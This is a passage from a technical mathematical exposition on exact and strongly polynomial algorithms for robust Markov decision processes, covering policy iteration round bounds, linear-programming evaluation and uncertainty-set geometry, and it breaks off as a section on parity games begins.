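One step of the MDP takes two moves in the game, so the discount per move has to be $\sqrt\gamma$, with the payoffs on nature's moves scaled up to compensate. If the square root is irrational, the game can instead use the slightly larger factor $(1+\gamma)/2$ and end with a small probability after each of nature's moves. For $\gamma=0.9$, the factor is 0.95 and the probability of ending is about 0.3%. Either way, a fixed discount in the MDP gives a fixed discount in the game.

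The theorem of Hansen and colleagues therefore covers every robust MDP for which this game is small. If each uncertainty set is a list of $K$ distributions, the game has $n+nm$ states and $nm+nmK$ actions, and strategy iteration solves it in strongly polynomial time. The same holds if each action has only a few possible next states, or if the uncertainty sets are small enough L1 balls. An L1 ball over $n$ next states has only $n(n-1)$ corners when its radius $\kappa$ is at most twice the smallest nominal probability, because each corner is then the nominal distribution with $\kappa/2$ of probability moved from one state to another.

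An L∞ ball, by contrast, can have exponentially many corners in the number of next states, although its description needs only the nominal probabilities and one radius. Suppose the number $n$ of next states is even and every nominal probability is at least the radius $\rho$. Each corner raises half of the probabilities by $\rho$ and lowers the other half by $\rho$. Any half can be raised, so there are $\binom{n}{n/2}$ corners, which is 184,756 for 20 next states and about $10^{29}$ for 100. Larger L1 balls can also have too many corners to list. With 20 equally likely next states and a radius of 1, nature can move all the probability from any ten states to one of the other ten, which makes 1,847,560 corners. A relative-entropy ball has a curved boundary, so no finite list of corners describes it.

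All these extra actions belong to nature. In the proof by Hansen and colleagues, the action that disappears for good always belongs to the first player, here the planner, so the number of rounds depends on the planner's $nm$ actions and not on the number of corners. The corners still affect the size of the game's description and the work of computing nature's best reply in every round. Hansen and colleagues assume that a strongly polynomial method computes this reply, and they suggest running strategy iteration for the opponent alone. Its bound is polynomial in the number of corners, so it doesn't help when that number is exponential.

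### The claim that robust MDPs were already solved

Several papers on robust MDPs cited the 2013 article by Hansen and colleagues for more than it proves. Ho and colleagues wrote in 2018 that with rectangular sets the optimal policy can be "computed using value or policy iteration in polynomial time". The later article *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* repeats the statement and also cites Iyengar. Behzadian and colleagues, who studied L∞ sets, wrote in 2021 that s-rectangular robust MDPs "can be solved in polynomial time", also citing Hansen and colleagues.

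In January 2026, Asadi and colleagues called the last of these claims an oversight and gave two reasons. The first is that the only known reduction, which they attribute to a 2024 paper by Chatterjee and colleagues on long-run average rewards, applies to (s,a)-rectangular sets, not s-rectangular ones. The second is that even for (s,a)-rectangular sets, the reduction adds an action for every corner of the uncertainty set, and an L∞ ball can have exponentially many corners.

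Both objections are correct, and the first concerns more than a missing proof. Turn-based games always have optimal strategies that never randomise, but with s-rectangular sets a planner may have to randomise. In the earlier example, choosing by a fair coin guaranteed 4.6, while the better single action guaranteed only 4.2. If nature had its own turn after the planner's action, it would see the result of the coin toss.

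Still, the mistake mattered little. All three papers make the claim in passing, in their introductions, and the problem they address is that general-purpose solvers are too slow in practice. They also don't say whether "solved" means exactly or approximately. If it means finding an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy for a fixed $\varepsilon$ and a fixed discount, value iteration with a linear program for each update is enough to prove the claim. The claim is also true of exact solutions for (s,a)-rectangular polytopes at a fixed discount, by the rounding argument in the previous section. But the cited work does not contain a proof for sets with too many corners, or any strongly polynomial bound for them.

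### Counting the rounds directly

The January paper bounded the number of policy improvements for L∞ sets without using a game. In May, *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) extended the proof to every compact (closed and bounded) uncertainty set. The argument below is the same, but maximises rewards instead of minimising costs.

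It uses the gap $g(s,a)$ from the previous section, the amount by which an action falls short at the optimal value. For a policy $\pi$, let $c$ be the largest gap among the actions it takes. This one number determines the policy's error up to a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$:

$$c\;\le\;\|V^*-V^\pi\|\;\le\;\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.$$

The lower bound holds because, as shown earlier, a policy loses at least the gap of its action in every state. For the upper bound, the definition of the gap gives $\mathcal{L}_\pi V^*(s)=V^*(s)-g(s,\pi(s))$, where $\mathcal{L}_\pi$ is the policy's operator, so $\mathcal{L}_\pi V^*\ge V^*-c$ in every state. The one-sided bound from the analysis of value iteration then gives $V^\pi\ge V^*-c/(1-\gamma)$.

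A planner loses only the gap $c$, the low end of this range, if it takes a bad action once and never returns to that state, but loses a discounted total of $c/(1-\gamma)$, the high end, if it returns at every step and repeats the mistake. In the machine example, running at full speed has a gap of 0.62 in state G, so the error of the policy "run" must lie between 0.62 and 6.2. The actual error is 3.9.

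Now suppose the policy $\pi_l$ in round $l$ is not optimal. Let $\hat s$ be the state where its action $\hat a$ has the largest gap, $c$. Suppose a later policy $\pi_k$ takes $\hat a$ in $\hat s$ again. Its error is then at least that same gap, which the upper bound ties to the earlier error:

$$\|V^*-V^{\pi_k}\|\;\ge\;g(\hat s,\hat a)=c\;\ge\;(1-\gamma)\,\|V^*-V^{\pi_l}\|.$$

But policy iteration with exact evaluation and greedy choices shrinks the error by at least the factor $\gamma$ in every round, so

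$$\|V^*-V^{\pi_k}\|\;\le\;\gamma^{k-l}\,\|V^*-V^{\pi_l}\|.$$

The error of $\pi_l$ is positive, so both inequalities can hold only if $1-\gamma\le\gamma^{k-l}$. This fails as soon as $k-l$ reaches

$$L=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log\gamma}\right\rfloor+1.$$

From round $l+L$ on, no policy takes $\hat a$ in $\hat s$. At $\gamma=0.9$, for example, $L=22$. After those 22 rounds, the error is less than a tenth of what it was at round $l$, but if a policy still took $\hat a$ in $\hat s$, the gap of $\hat a$ alone would make the error at least a tenth of that.

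To count the rounds, look only at rounds $0, L, 2L$ and so on. Each of these policies that isn't optimal contains a state-action pair that none of the later ones contains, so these pairs are all different. There are $nm$ pairs, and the policy is therefore optimal after at most $nmL$ rounds. With the fixed rule for breaking ties that Asadi and colleagues use, the algorithm needs at most two more rounds to notice this and stop. The number of policy improvements is thus

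$$O\!\left(nm\,\frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log\gamma}\right).$$

The count can be reduced slightly, because an action with the largest gap in a suboptimal policy has a positive gap, and every state has at least one action with a gap of zero. So at most $n(m-1)$ pairs can disappear in this way, and $n(m-1)L$ rounds are enough.

The proof requires only that the robust operators preserve order and contract distances, which holds whether the uncertainty sets are finite lists, polytopes or curved sets. Compactness guarantees that a worst distribution exists, but the counting argument also works with an infimum. Hansen and colleagues add up the errors over all states before comparing them, which puts a factor of $\log N$ in their bound. The newer proof avoids this factor by using the largest error in any one state. For an ordinary MDP with 500 states, 10 actions per state and $\gamma=0.9$, their bound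 is about 704,000 rounds, and the newer one is 99,000.

The planner cannot use the argument to speed up the algorithm, because the gaps depend on the optimal values, which are unknown until the end. The set of actions in use also does not shrink steadily, since a suboptimal action may leave the policy and come back several times before the proof rules it out.

### The bound and the measured counts

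For 500 states and 10 actions, the smaller count gives the following guarantees.

| $\gamma$ | Rounds until an action is eliminated ($L$) | Bound on the number of improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 9,000 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 99,000 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 2,065,500 |
| 0.999 | 6,905 | 31,072,500 |

For $\gamma = 0.9$, $0.99$ and $0.999$, $L$ equals the number of sweeps for which value iteration kept choosing the wrong action in the previous section, because both are the number of times 1 must be multiplied by $\gamma$ to get down to $1-\gamma$. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $L$ grows slightly faster than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is polynomial only when the discount is fixed.

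In Iyengar's experiments with problems of this size at $\gamma=0.9$, policy iteration took about three rounds. The May paper reports similar behaviour on more structured problems. Asadi and colleagues ran policy iteration in exact fractions on five families of problems with up to 256 states, using L1 and L∞ sets. On four standard families, including grid navigation, inventory control and machine replacement, the number of rounds grew very slowly with the number of states and stayed in the low double digits. They designed the fifth family, a long chain, to make the number of rounds proportional to the number of states.

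The corridor of 100 states from the previous section shows how a chain can require many rounds of policy improvement, even without uncertainty. Suppose policy iteration starts with the policy that always quits. In the first round, only the last state switches, because no other state offers anything better than quitting. The second-to-last state switches in the next round, because the last state now has a positive value. The improvement moves back one state per round and takes 100 rounds to reach the first state.

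At $\gamma=0.5$, where $L$ is 2 and there are 100 suboptimal pairs, the bound for this corridor is 200 rounds, and policy iteration needs 100. Some problems therefore need about $n$ rounds at a fixed discount, so any worst-case bound must grow with the number of states. The gap between 99,000 and three reflects how far typical problems are from the worst case. The bound has to allow for suboptimal actions that disappear one at a time, but in the random problems most of them disappeared in the first round or two.

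### Every round needs an exact evaluation

The 99,000 in the table is a number of policy improvements. Each improvement requires the exact robust value of the current policy. The theorem assumes a black-box method that finds this value by solving a robust Markov chain, and the 99,000 does not include that method's running time.

The improvement step also has to solve an inner problem for every state-action pair. Asadi and colleagues show that the same black box can solve all of these in a single call. They build a second robust Markov chain with one state for each pair $(s,a)$, where nature chooses from $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, and one absorbing state for each original state. The absorbing state for $s'$ gives a reward of $(1-\gamma)V^\pi(s')$ at every step, so its value is $V^\pi(s')$, and solving the chain gives the worst-case value of every action in every state. Each round therefore takes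 two calls, the second on a chain with $nm+n$ states.

The count of policy improvements would not hold with an approximate evaluator. In the near-tie example, the better action is ahead by $9\cdot10^{-k}$, so an error of $5\cdot10^{-k}$ in the computed values is enough to hide the difference. Policy iteration finds the better action in one round only if the evaluator is accurate to about $k$ digits. The evaluation then depends on the number of digits, as value iteration did.

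The theorem's implications for running time therefore depend on the uncertainty sets. For polytopes given by rational inequalities, a linear program evaluates each policy in polynomial time. The numbers don't gain digits from round to round, because each evaluation uses only the original data and the current policy. With a polynomial number of rounds, the whole algorithm is exact and runs in polynomial time at a fixed discount. It is not known to be strongly polynomial, because the known time bounds for general linear programs depend on the number of digits in the coefficients. If the evaluator is strongly polynomial, the whole algorithm is too. With curved sets the values may be irrational, so a polynomial number of calls to an exact evaluator does not by itself guarantee polynomial running time on a computer that works with finitely many digits.

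## Computing the worst-case value of a policy exactly

Each round of policy iteration starts by computing the exact robust value of the current policy. With the policy fixed, only nature still has choices to make, so this means solving a robust Markov chain. Work from 2026 gives two exact methods. One writes the evaluation as a linear program of modest size, and the other applies policy iteration to nature's choices and bounds the number of rounds. Throughout, $r(s)$ is the reward of the policy's action in state $s$, assumed not to depend on the next state, and $\mathcal{P}(s)$ is the uncertainty set of that action.

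### A linear program for one policy

Iyengar's convex program for a fixed policy maximises $\sum_sV(s)$ subject to $V(s)\le r(s)+\gamma\,p\cdot V$ for every $p$ in $\mathcal{P}(s)$, where $p\cdot V$ is the expected next value. If $\mathcal{P}(s)$ is a polytope, only the constraints at its corners are needed, but it can have exponentially many corners. In April 2026, Suilen and Pérez used linear programming duality to replace these constraints with a few.

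Suppose inequalities $D_sp\le b_s$ describe the set, including those that make $p$ a probability distribution. Give each inequality a multiplier $w\ge0$, and choose the multipliers so that $D_s^{\top}w=-\gamma V$. Then every $p$ in the set satisfies

$$\gamma\,p\cdot V=-w\cdot D_sp\;\ge\;-w\cdot b_s.$$

A single vector $w$ thus proves a lower bound for all distributions at once. By the duality theorem, the best such bound equals nature's minimum. The infinitely many constraints on $V(s)$ therefore hold exactly when some suitable $w$ has $V(s)\le r(s)-b_s\cdot w$. The program can search for $w$ and $V$ together:

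$$\max_{V,w}\;\sum_sV(s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(s)\le r(s)-b_s\cdot w_s,\quad D_s^{\top}w_s=-\gamma V,\quad w_s\ge0\quad\text{for all }s.$$

This is a linear program because $D_s$ and $b_s$ are data and no constraint multiplies two unknowns. If each set has at most $h$ inequalities, the program has at most $(h+1)n$ variables and $(2h+1)n$ constraints.

In the machine example, take the policy "run" and let $p$ be the probability of staying in G. The inequality $p\ge0.7$ gets a multiplier $l$ and $p\le0.9$ gets a multiplier $u$. The constraints for G become

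$$V(G)\le10+0.9\,V(B)+0.7\,l-0.9\,u,\qquad l-u=0.9\,\big(V(G)-V(B)\big),\qquad l,u\ge0.$$

At the solution, $V(G)\approx63.01$, $V(B)\approx49.32$, $l\approx12.33$ and $u=0$. The multiplier $l$ is the rate at which the action's worst-case value rises with the lower limit, so raising the limit from 0.70 to 0.71 for a single use of the action would add about 0.12 to that value. The upper limit has no effect, so its multiplier $u$ is zero.

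The saving is large when a set has many corners. The L∞ ball over 20 next states that had 184,756 corners needs only 42 inequalities: an upper and a lower limit for each probability, and two that make the probabilities sum to 1. By contrast, an L1 ball described using only the probabilities can need an inequality for almost every subset of the next states, or about a million for 20 states. Adding a variable $u(s')$ for each next state solves this. Two inequalities per state force $u(s')\ge|p(s')-q(s')|$, and one more limits the sum of the $u(s')$ to the radius. Zhong and Ye allow such auxiliary variables in all their uncertainty sets, and duality handles them in the same way.

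The same trick does not solve the planner's whole problem in one step, because the constraints for the optimal value still contain products of nature's probabilities and the values, both of which are unknown.

Each round of Suilen and Pérez's robust policy iteration solves one linear program to evaluate the policy and a small linear program for every state-action pair. If the number of rounds is polynomial, this gives an exact polynomial-time algorithm at a fixed discount. Suilen and Pérez take their bound on the number of rounds directly from ordinary MDPs. This step needs more justification, because Ye's proof of such a bound uses a linear program that robust MDPs lack. Their theorem is still correct, because the direct count of policy improvements gives a smaller bound. For 500 states, 10 actions and $\gamma=0.9$, their bound is about 331 million rounds, compared with 99,000 from the direct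 count.

When Suilen and Pérez wrote their paper, no one knew a strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programs, so this method did not give a strongly polynomial algorithm for robust MDPs. In January, Asadi and colleagues had found a method for L∞ sets that avoids linear programming.

### Probability still to be moved

Their method is the loop that Satia and Lave used in 1973, in which nature runs policy iteration against a fixed policy. Each round takes little computation, since it solves one linear system and then sorts the states to find the new distributions. The total computation also depends on the number of rounds.

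To bound the number of rounds here, Asadi and colleagues track how much probability nature has yet to move from one next state to another. The proof that bounded the planner's rounds rules out one action at a time. Here it would allow exponentially many rounds, because nature's actions are the corners of the uncertainty sets.

Let $V_k$ be the value in round $k$, let $V^\pi$ be the policy's true robust value, and let $E_k=\|V_k-V^\pi\|$ be the error. In a given state $s$, let $p_k$ be nature's current distribution and $p^*$ the worst one at $V^\pi$. Take two next states $i$ and $j$, where $j$ has the higher true value. The probability still to be moved from $j$ to $i$ is

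$$x_k=\min\{\,p^*(i)-p_k(i),\;\;p_k(j)-p^*(j)\,\}.$$

Multiplying it by what the move is worth gives the potential $x_k\,(V^\pi(j)-V^\pi(i))$. Let $F_k$ be the largest potential over all choices of $s$, $i$ and $j$. It determines the error up to a factor that depends only on $n$ and $\gamma$:

$$\gamma F_k\;\le\;E_k\;\le\;\frac{\gamma\,n^2}{1-\gamma}\,F_k.$$

For the lower bound, moving the amount $x_k$ from $j$ to $i$ brings both probabilities closer to their values in $p^*$, so they stay within their limits and nature is allowed to make the move. The move lowers the expected true value by the potential, and switching to $p^*$ lowers it at least as much. Nature's current choice therefore overestimates the value of $s$ by at least $\gamma$ times the potential.

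The upper bound comes from turning $p_k$ into $p^*$ by transferring probability between pairs of states. This takes at most $n^2$ transfers, and each contributes at most $F_k$. Only $n-1$ transfers are necessary, but using the smaller number would only change a logarithm later. Over an infinite horizon, the one-step losses add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest of them.

Now take the triple $(s,i,j)$ with the largest potential in round $k$, and suppose that in a later round $l$ more than half of its $x_k$ still has to be moved. The two bounds then give

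$$E_l\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma F_k}{2}\;\ge\;\frac{1-\gamma}{2n^2}\,E_k.$$

However, the error shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$ in every round, so $E_l\le\gamma^{\,l-k}E_k$. Both can hold only if

$$l-k\;\le\;H=\frac{\log\big(2n^2/(1-\gamma)\big)}{\log(1/\gamma)}.$$

After more than $H$ rounds, at least half of the amount has been moved permanently. With 500 states and $\gamma=0.9$, this takes 147 rounds.

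### Why the halving has to stop

An amount can halve forever without reaching zero, and with curved uncertainty sets the loop may never finish. For L∞ sets, however, the possible amounts are limited because nature finds its distributions with the two-pointer method. This method leaves every probability at its nominal value plus or minus the radius $\rho$, at 0, or at 1, except for at most one that takes up the remainder. Every amount $x_k$ in a given state is therefore a sum of the same $2n+1$ numbers (the nominal probabilities, 1, and $\rho,2\rho,\dots,n\rho$), each multiplied by an integer from $-2$ to 2.

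There are exponentially many such sums, but Asadi and colleagues show that they occupy only on the order of $n\log n$ intervals between consecutive powers of 2.

The proof is by contradiction. If there were too many sizes, one could pick a long list of sums, each far larger than the one before. No combination of these sums with small integer coefficients, not all zero, could then equal zero, because the largest term would outweigh all the others combined. But all the sums are built from the same $2n+1$ numbers, so if the list is long enough, Siegel's lemma from number theory guarantees that some such combination does equal zero.

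Asadi and colleagues first proved this with an unspecified constant. Shortly afterwards Aletheia, a mathematics research agent from Google DeepMind, independently found a version with explicit numbers. For sums of $N$ numbers with integer coefficients between $-C$ and $C$, it allows at most

$$(2N-1)\big(\lfloor\log_2(2NC+1)\rfloor+2\big)$$

positive sizes. With 10 states there are 21 numbers and about $5\times10^{14}$ ways to choose the coefficients, but at most 328 sizes.

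The bound on the number of rounds follows by multiplication. There are at most $n^3$ triples, each can drop to a smaller size $O(n\log n)$ times, and each drop takes about $H$ rounds. Nature's policy iteration therefore ends within

$$O\!\left(n^4\log n\cdot\frac{\log\big((1-\gamma)/n^2\big)}{\log\gamma}\right)$$

rounds. The last factor contains another $\log n$, so at a fixed discount the bound is of order $n^4\log^2n$. None of these quantities depends on the number of digits in the data, which makes the evaluation strongly polynomial. With the bound on the planner's rounds, so is the whole algorithm.

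The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. For 500 states at $\gamma=0.9$, the explicit version of the lemma ensures only that a single evaluation finishes within about $5\times10^{14}$ rounds.

### L1 sets

The argument fails for L1 balls because nature may be unable to make the move from $j$ to $i$. Take four equally likely next states with values 0, 1, 9 and 10, and an L1 radius of 0.2. The worst distribution moves 0.1 from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0. Suppose nature has instead moved 0.1 from the state worth 9 to the state worth 1.

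| Value of next state | Nominal | Nature's current choice | Worst choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Nature has already used the whole radius, and the expected values under the two distributions, 4.2 and 4.0, differ by only 0.2. The January potential still indicates a possible gain of 1 from moving 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst, so it no longer gives a lower bound on the error.

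In May, Asadi and colleagues replaced it by one based on cumulative probabilities. Sort the next states from the lowest true value to the highest, $V^\pi(1)\le\dots\le V^\pi(n)$, and let $F_k(i)$ now be the total probability that nature's current distribution gives to the $i$ lowest. For both L1 and L∞ balls, the worst distribution gives the $i$ lowest states at least as much probability as any other distribution in the set does, for every $i$ at the same time. Writing $F^*(i)$ for its cumulative probabilities, we get

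$$(p_k-p^*)\cdot V^\pi=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(F^*(i)-F_k(i)\big)\big(V^\pi(i+1)-V^\pi(i)\big).$$

No term in this sum is negative. In the example, the cumulative probabilities differ by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the steps in value are 1, 8 and 1, so the terms are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which add up to 0.2.

The new potential is the largest of these terms over all states. It is at least a $1/n$ share of the sum, so the factor $n^2$ in the upper bound on the error drops to $n$. The proof also has to follow only pairs $(s,i)$, of which there are at most $n^2$, instead of triples. The halving argument and the lemma on sizes then work as before and give

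$$O\!\left(n^3\log n\cdot\frac{\log\big((1-\gamma)/n\big)}{\log\gamma}\right)$$

rounds for both kinds of set. For L∞ sets this saves a factor of $n$, and for L1 sets it was the first polynomial bound.

The May paper's experiments recorded the total number of nature's rounds in each run, as well as the planner's rounds described in the previous section. The main tests used a radius of 0.05 and $\gamma=0.5$.

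On the four standard families, nature's round counts also stayed in the low double digits with 256 states, while $n^3$ alone is about 17 million. Other discount factors gave similar trends, and the gap between the counts and the theoretical bound grew as $\gamma$ approached 1. The tests give no evidence that nature needs close to the guaranteed number of rounds, but they provide little evidence about the worst case. The only family designed to be hard, the long chain, was hard for the planner, and the paper leaves lower bounds for robust MDPs as an open question. Round counts also exclude the computation needed for exact fractions, which grow longer in larger problems.

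### Only the order of the values matters

In October, Zhong and Ye found a much smaller bound by tracking values instead of probabilities. They use the fact that for L1 balls and interval sets, the worst distribution depends only on the order of the next states' values. This follows from the sorting methods, which find that distribution by ranking the states by value, without using the size of the differences.

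If $V_k$ orders the states the same way as $V^\pi$, nature's next choice is therefore exactly right. In the machine example, the midpoint probabilities gave values for the policy "run" that were far too high in both states, but the value was still higher for a working machine than for a broken one, so nature found the worst distributions in one step.

When the ranking is wrong, let $\Delta_k$ be the worst mistake in it, meaning the largest true difference $V^\pi(i)-V^\pi(j)$ for any pair with $V_k(i)\le V_k(j)$. Two inequalities connect it to the error:

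$$\Delta_k\le E_k,\qquad E_{k+1}\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta_k.$$

The left inequality holds because $V_k\ge V^\pi$. If $V_k(i)\le V_k(j)$, then $V^\pi(i)\le V_k(i)\le V_k(j)\le V^\pi(j)+E_k$. For the right inequality, we can lower some entries of $V^\pi$ by at most $\Delta_k$ so that the adjusted values order the states as $V_k$ does. Nature's next distribution minimizes the expected adjusted value, so the expected value of $V^\pi$ under that distribution exceeds its minimum by at most $\Delta_k$.

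Let $T$ be the smallest whole number with $\gamma^T<(1-\gamma)/2$, which is 29 at $\gamma=0.9$. Combining the inequalities with the usual shrinking of the error gives

$$\Delta_{k+T}\le E_{k+T}\le\frac{\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\,\Delta_k<\frac{\Delta_k}{2}.$$

So $\Delta_k$ falls to a smaller size every $T$ rounds until it reaches zero. But it is always a difference between two entries of $V^\pi$, and the differences between $n\ge2$ numbers have at most $2n-3$ sizes.

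We can prove this by sorting the numbers and listing the gaps between neighbours from smallest to largest. Every difference is a sum of some of these gaps. If its largest gap is the $j$th on the list, the difference is at least that gap and at most the sum of the first $j$ gaps. The smallest gap contributes one size. Each later gap adds at most two new sizes, because it either exceeds the sum of the gaps before it or at most doubles that sum when added to it. There are at most $n-1$ gaps, so there are at most $1+2(n-2)=2n-3$ sizes.

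Nature therefore needs at most $(2n-3)T+2$ rounds. For 500 states at $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is 28,915, compared with $5\times10^{14}$ from the January argument. The bound does not depend on the nominal probabilities or radii, so the number-theoretic lemma is no longer needed.

### Counting every operation

Zhong and Ye also put the costs of the two loops together. Let $A$ be the total number of state-action pairs. Let $C_{\text{in}}$ be the number of operations needed to solve the inner problems for one policy, $C_{\text{out}}$ the number for all $A$ pairs, and $G$ a bound on the number of sizes in an argument like the one above. At a fixed discount, robust policy iteration takes

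$$O\Big((A-n+1)\big[(1+G)(n^3+C_{\text{in}})+C_{\text{out}}\big]\Big)$$

arithmetic operations and comparisons. The factor $A-n+1$ comes from the planner's rounds and $1+G$ from nature's. Each of nature's rounds solves a linear system, which takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, and then $n$ inner problems. The planner's improvement step adds $C_{\text{out}}$.

The formula reduces the question for a new kind of uncertainty set to solving the inner problem quickly and bounding $G$. The distributions that solve the inner problem must also have a polynomial number of digits, whatever the values are. Zhong and Ye obtain the following bounds.

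| Uncertainty sets | Bound on $G$ | Total operations at a fixed discount |
|---|---|---|
| L1 balls, intervals, weighted L∞ balls | $2n-3$ | $O\big((A-n+1)(n^4+An)\big)$ |
| Weighted L1 balls, Wasserstein balls | $O(n^4)$ | $O\big((A-n+1)(n^7+An\log n)\big)$ |

For plain L1 and L∞ balls, they calculate that the May bounds give $O(A\,(n^6\log^2n+An))$ operations. General interval sets, weighted L1 balls and Wasserstein balls had no strongly polynomial bound before.

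A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution that can be reached from the nominal one by moving probability between states at a total cost within a given budget. Moving a unit of probability from state $i$ to state $j$ has a set cost, often a power of the distance between them. Weighted L1 balls also fit this description, with the cost per unit moved equal to the sum of the two states' weights.

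With transport costs, the order of the values no longer determines the worst distribution. Suppose the nominal distribution is $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, the budget is 0.3, and the three states lie one unit apart on a line, so that moving a unit of probability costs 1 between neighbours and 2 between the ends. With values 10, 4 and 0, the mean falls most if the whole budget is used to move 0.3 from the first state to the second, which lowers the mean by 6 per unit of cost. If the second state is worth 5.5 instead, the order of the values is unchanged, but the best move is now from the second state to the third, which lowers the mean by 5.5 per unit of cost, compared with 4.5 for moving probability from the first state to the second.

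| Values | Worst distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 4, 0 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 4.4 |
| 10, 5.5, 0 | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 5.0 |

Both lists of values have the same order, but nature's best choices differ. To solve the inner problem, Zhong and Ye put a price $\lambda$ on the budget. Writing $c(i,j)$ for the cost of a move and $B$ for the budget, the minimum is

$$\max_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big\{\sum_iq(i)\,\min_j\big[v(j)+\lambda\,c(i,j)\big]-\lambda B\Big\}.$$

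At a given price, each state's probability moves to the state where value plus transport cost is lowest. In the example, the best prices are 6 and 5.5, which are the gains per unit of cost from the chosen moves. Nature's choice now depends on comparisons between such prices as well as on the order of the values. Zhong and Ye show that one of $O(n^4)$ fixed numbers bounds the error these comparisons can cause. This gives the larger bound on $G$ in the table and the seventh power of $n$.

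### One linear program for the whole run

Suilen and Pérez's linear program evaluates one policy, while a single linear program by Zhong and Ye gives the optimal robust value and every optimal stationary policy. Zhong and Ye's program is exact, whereas the earlier convex formulation by Grand-Clément and Petrik smoothed the maximum over actions. Zhong and Ye avoid the nonconvex constraints by encoding a complete run of policy iteration in the program, with new variables for each round.

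For round $k$, these variables include the values $V_k(s)$, the policy's probabilities $\pi_k(a\mid s)$ and the worst-case action values $t_k(s,a)$. Duality keeps each $t_k(s,a)$ at or below nature's minimum. Let $K$ be a number larger than any value that can occur. The constraint

$$V_k(s)\le t_k(s,a)+2K\,\big(1-\pi_k(a\mid s)\big)$$

then limits $V_k(s)$ when the policy takes action $a$ and has no effect otherwise. Maximising the sum of the values, and after that the sum of the $t_k(s,a)$, gives the exact robust value of the policy and the worst-case values of all actions.

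To improve the policy, the program has to recognise the best actions with linear constraints alone. Let $y_k(s)$ be at least every action value in state $s$, and minimise it, so that it equals the largest one. Then give each action a marker $z_k(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 with

$$z_k(s,a)\ge1-\frac{y_k(s)-t_k(s,a)}{\varepsilon},$$

and minimise the markers. Here $\varepsilon$ is no larger than the smallest positive gap that rational data of the given length allow. A best action has no gap, so its marker must be 1. For every other action the gap is at least $\varepsilon$, so its marker can fall to 0. The next policy takes the first marked action in each state.

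These steps have to happen in order, but a linear program has only one objective. Zhong and Ye therefore add the objectives together, each multiplied by a power of a huge number $W$. Earlier objectives get so much more weight that no combined gain in later ones can offset a loss in an earlier one. The optimal solutions correspond to runs of policy iteration, although most feasible solutions do not.

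At a fixed discount, the number of variables and constraints is of order $AN$, where $N$ is the total number of states, actions, variables and constraints in the input. The problem therefore has an exact linear programming form of polynomial size, but solving it this way is impractical for real problems. For the machine example, with three state-action pairs and $\gamma=0.9$, the program contains 87 policy updates and combines 439 objectives, with a largest weight of $W^{438}$. Policy iteration solves the same problem in two rounds.

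### Strongly polynomial linear programming

The bounds so far cover uncertainty sets of particular shapes. Zhong and Ye explain that their method could not simply be extended to all polytopes, because such a result would have settled a famous open question about linear programming.

Zhong and Ye's proof turns a linear program that minimises $c\cdot x$ over a bounded polyhedron into a robust MDP with one state, one action and $\gamma=\tfrac12$. Nature picks a point $x$ of the polyhedron, which sets the reward to $\tfrac12\,c\cdot x$. At this discount factor, a constant reward is worth twice its size in total, so the robust value equals the minimum of $c\cdot x$. They then show that computing such minima is enough to solve any rational linear program in strongly polynomial time.

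This construction uses uncertain rewards, which their model allows, but fixed rewards would also work. If an action leads only to states with known values, finding its worst-case value means minimising a linear function over a polytope of distributions, and one can shift and scale any bounded polyhedron to fit inside the set of distributions.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Whether one existed was one of Stephen Smale's problems for the twenty-first century, and Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes it as one of the two big open problems in optimization. Huiberts explains that the best earlier guarantees allowed the number of arithmetic operations to grow with the number of digits in the data.

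Together with the earlier theorems, this implies that every (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP with rational polytopes as uncertainty sets has a strongly polynomial algorithm at a fixed discount. The conclusion is an inference from combining the results. It follows from Suilen and Pérez's version of robust policy iteration in three steps:

1. The planner needs at most about $n(m-1)L$ rounds, a number that depends only on $n$, $m$ and the fixed $\gamma$.
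2. Each round solves $1+nm$ linear programs. Their numbers of variables and constraints are polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and inequalities, so a strongly polynomial solver needs only polynomially many operations for each.
3. Numbers keep a polynomial length, because every evaluation starts again from the original data, as in the polynomial-time argument.

Zhong and Ye's large linear program leads to the same conclusion. They had already noted in October that a strongly polynomial algorithm for their family of linear programs would give one for these robust MDPs, since the program can be constructed in strongly polynomial time when the discount is fixed. Their reduction in the other direction shows that a strongly polynomial algorithm for the robust problem over all polytopes would also give one for linear programming.

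The inference requires a solver that meets the full definition of strongly polynomial, including the limit on the length of intermediate numbers. It also requires a fixed discount factor, because $L$ can be exponential in the number of digits of $\gamma$. It does not extend to relative-entropy balls or other curved sets, whose inner problems are not linear programs.

Zhong and Ye's bounds remain useful for L1 balls and intervals because they give an explicit power of $n$ and apply to a method that requires only sorting and solving linear systems.

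## Where exact solution is still hard

The fast exact algorithms treat $\gamma$ as a constant and assume that the uncertainty sets are defined by linear inequalities and that nature chooses separately for each action. When $\gamma$ is part of the input, the problem includes games that had no known polynomial-time algorithm for decades, although results from late 2026 now solve it. When the sets are curved or nature's choices are linked across actions, the optimal value can be irrational, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for comparing it exactly with a given number.

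### Parity games

In a parity game, two players move a token along the edges of a finite directed graph forever. Each vertex has a whole-number priority and belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge when the token is there. The first player wins if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and otherwise the second wins. Finding the winner is equivalent to checking a system against a formula of the modal μ-calculus, a central problem in formal verification. Calude and colleagues found a quasipolynomial algorithm in 2017, meaning that the exponent in its running time grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input length.

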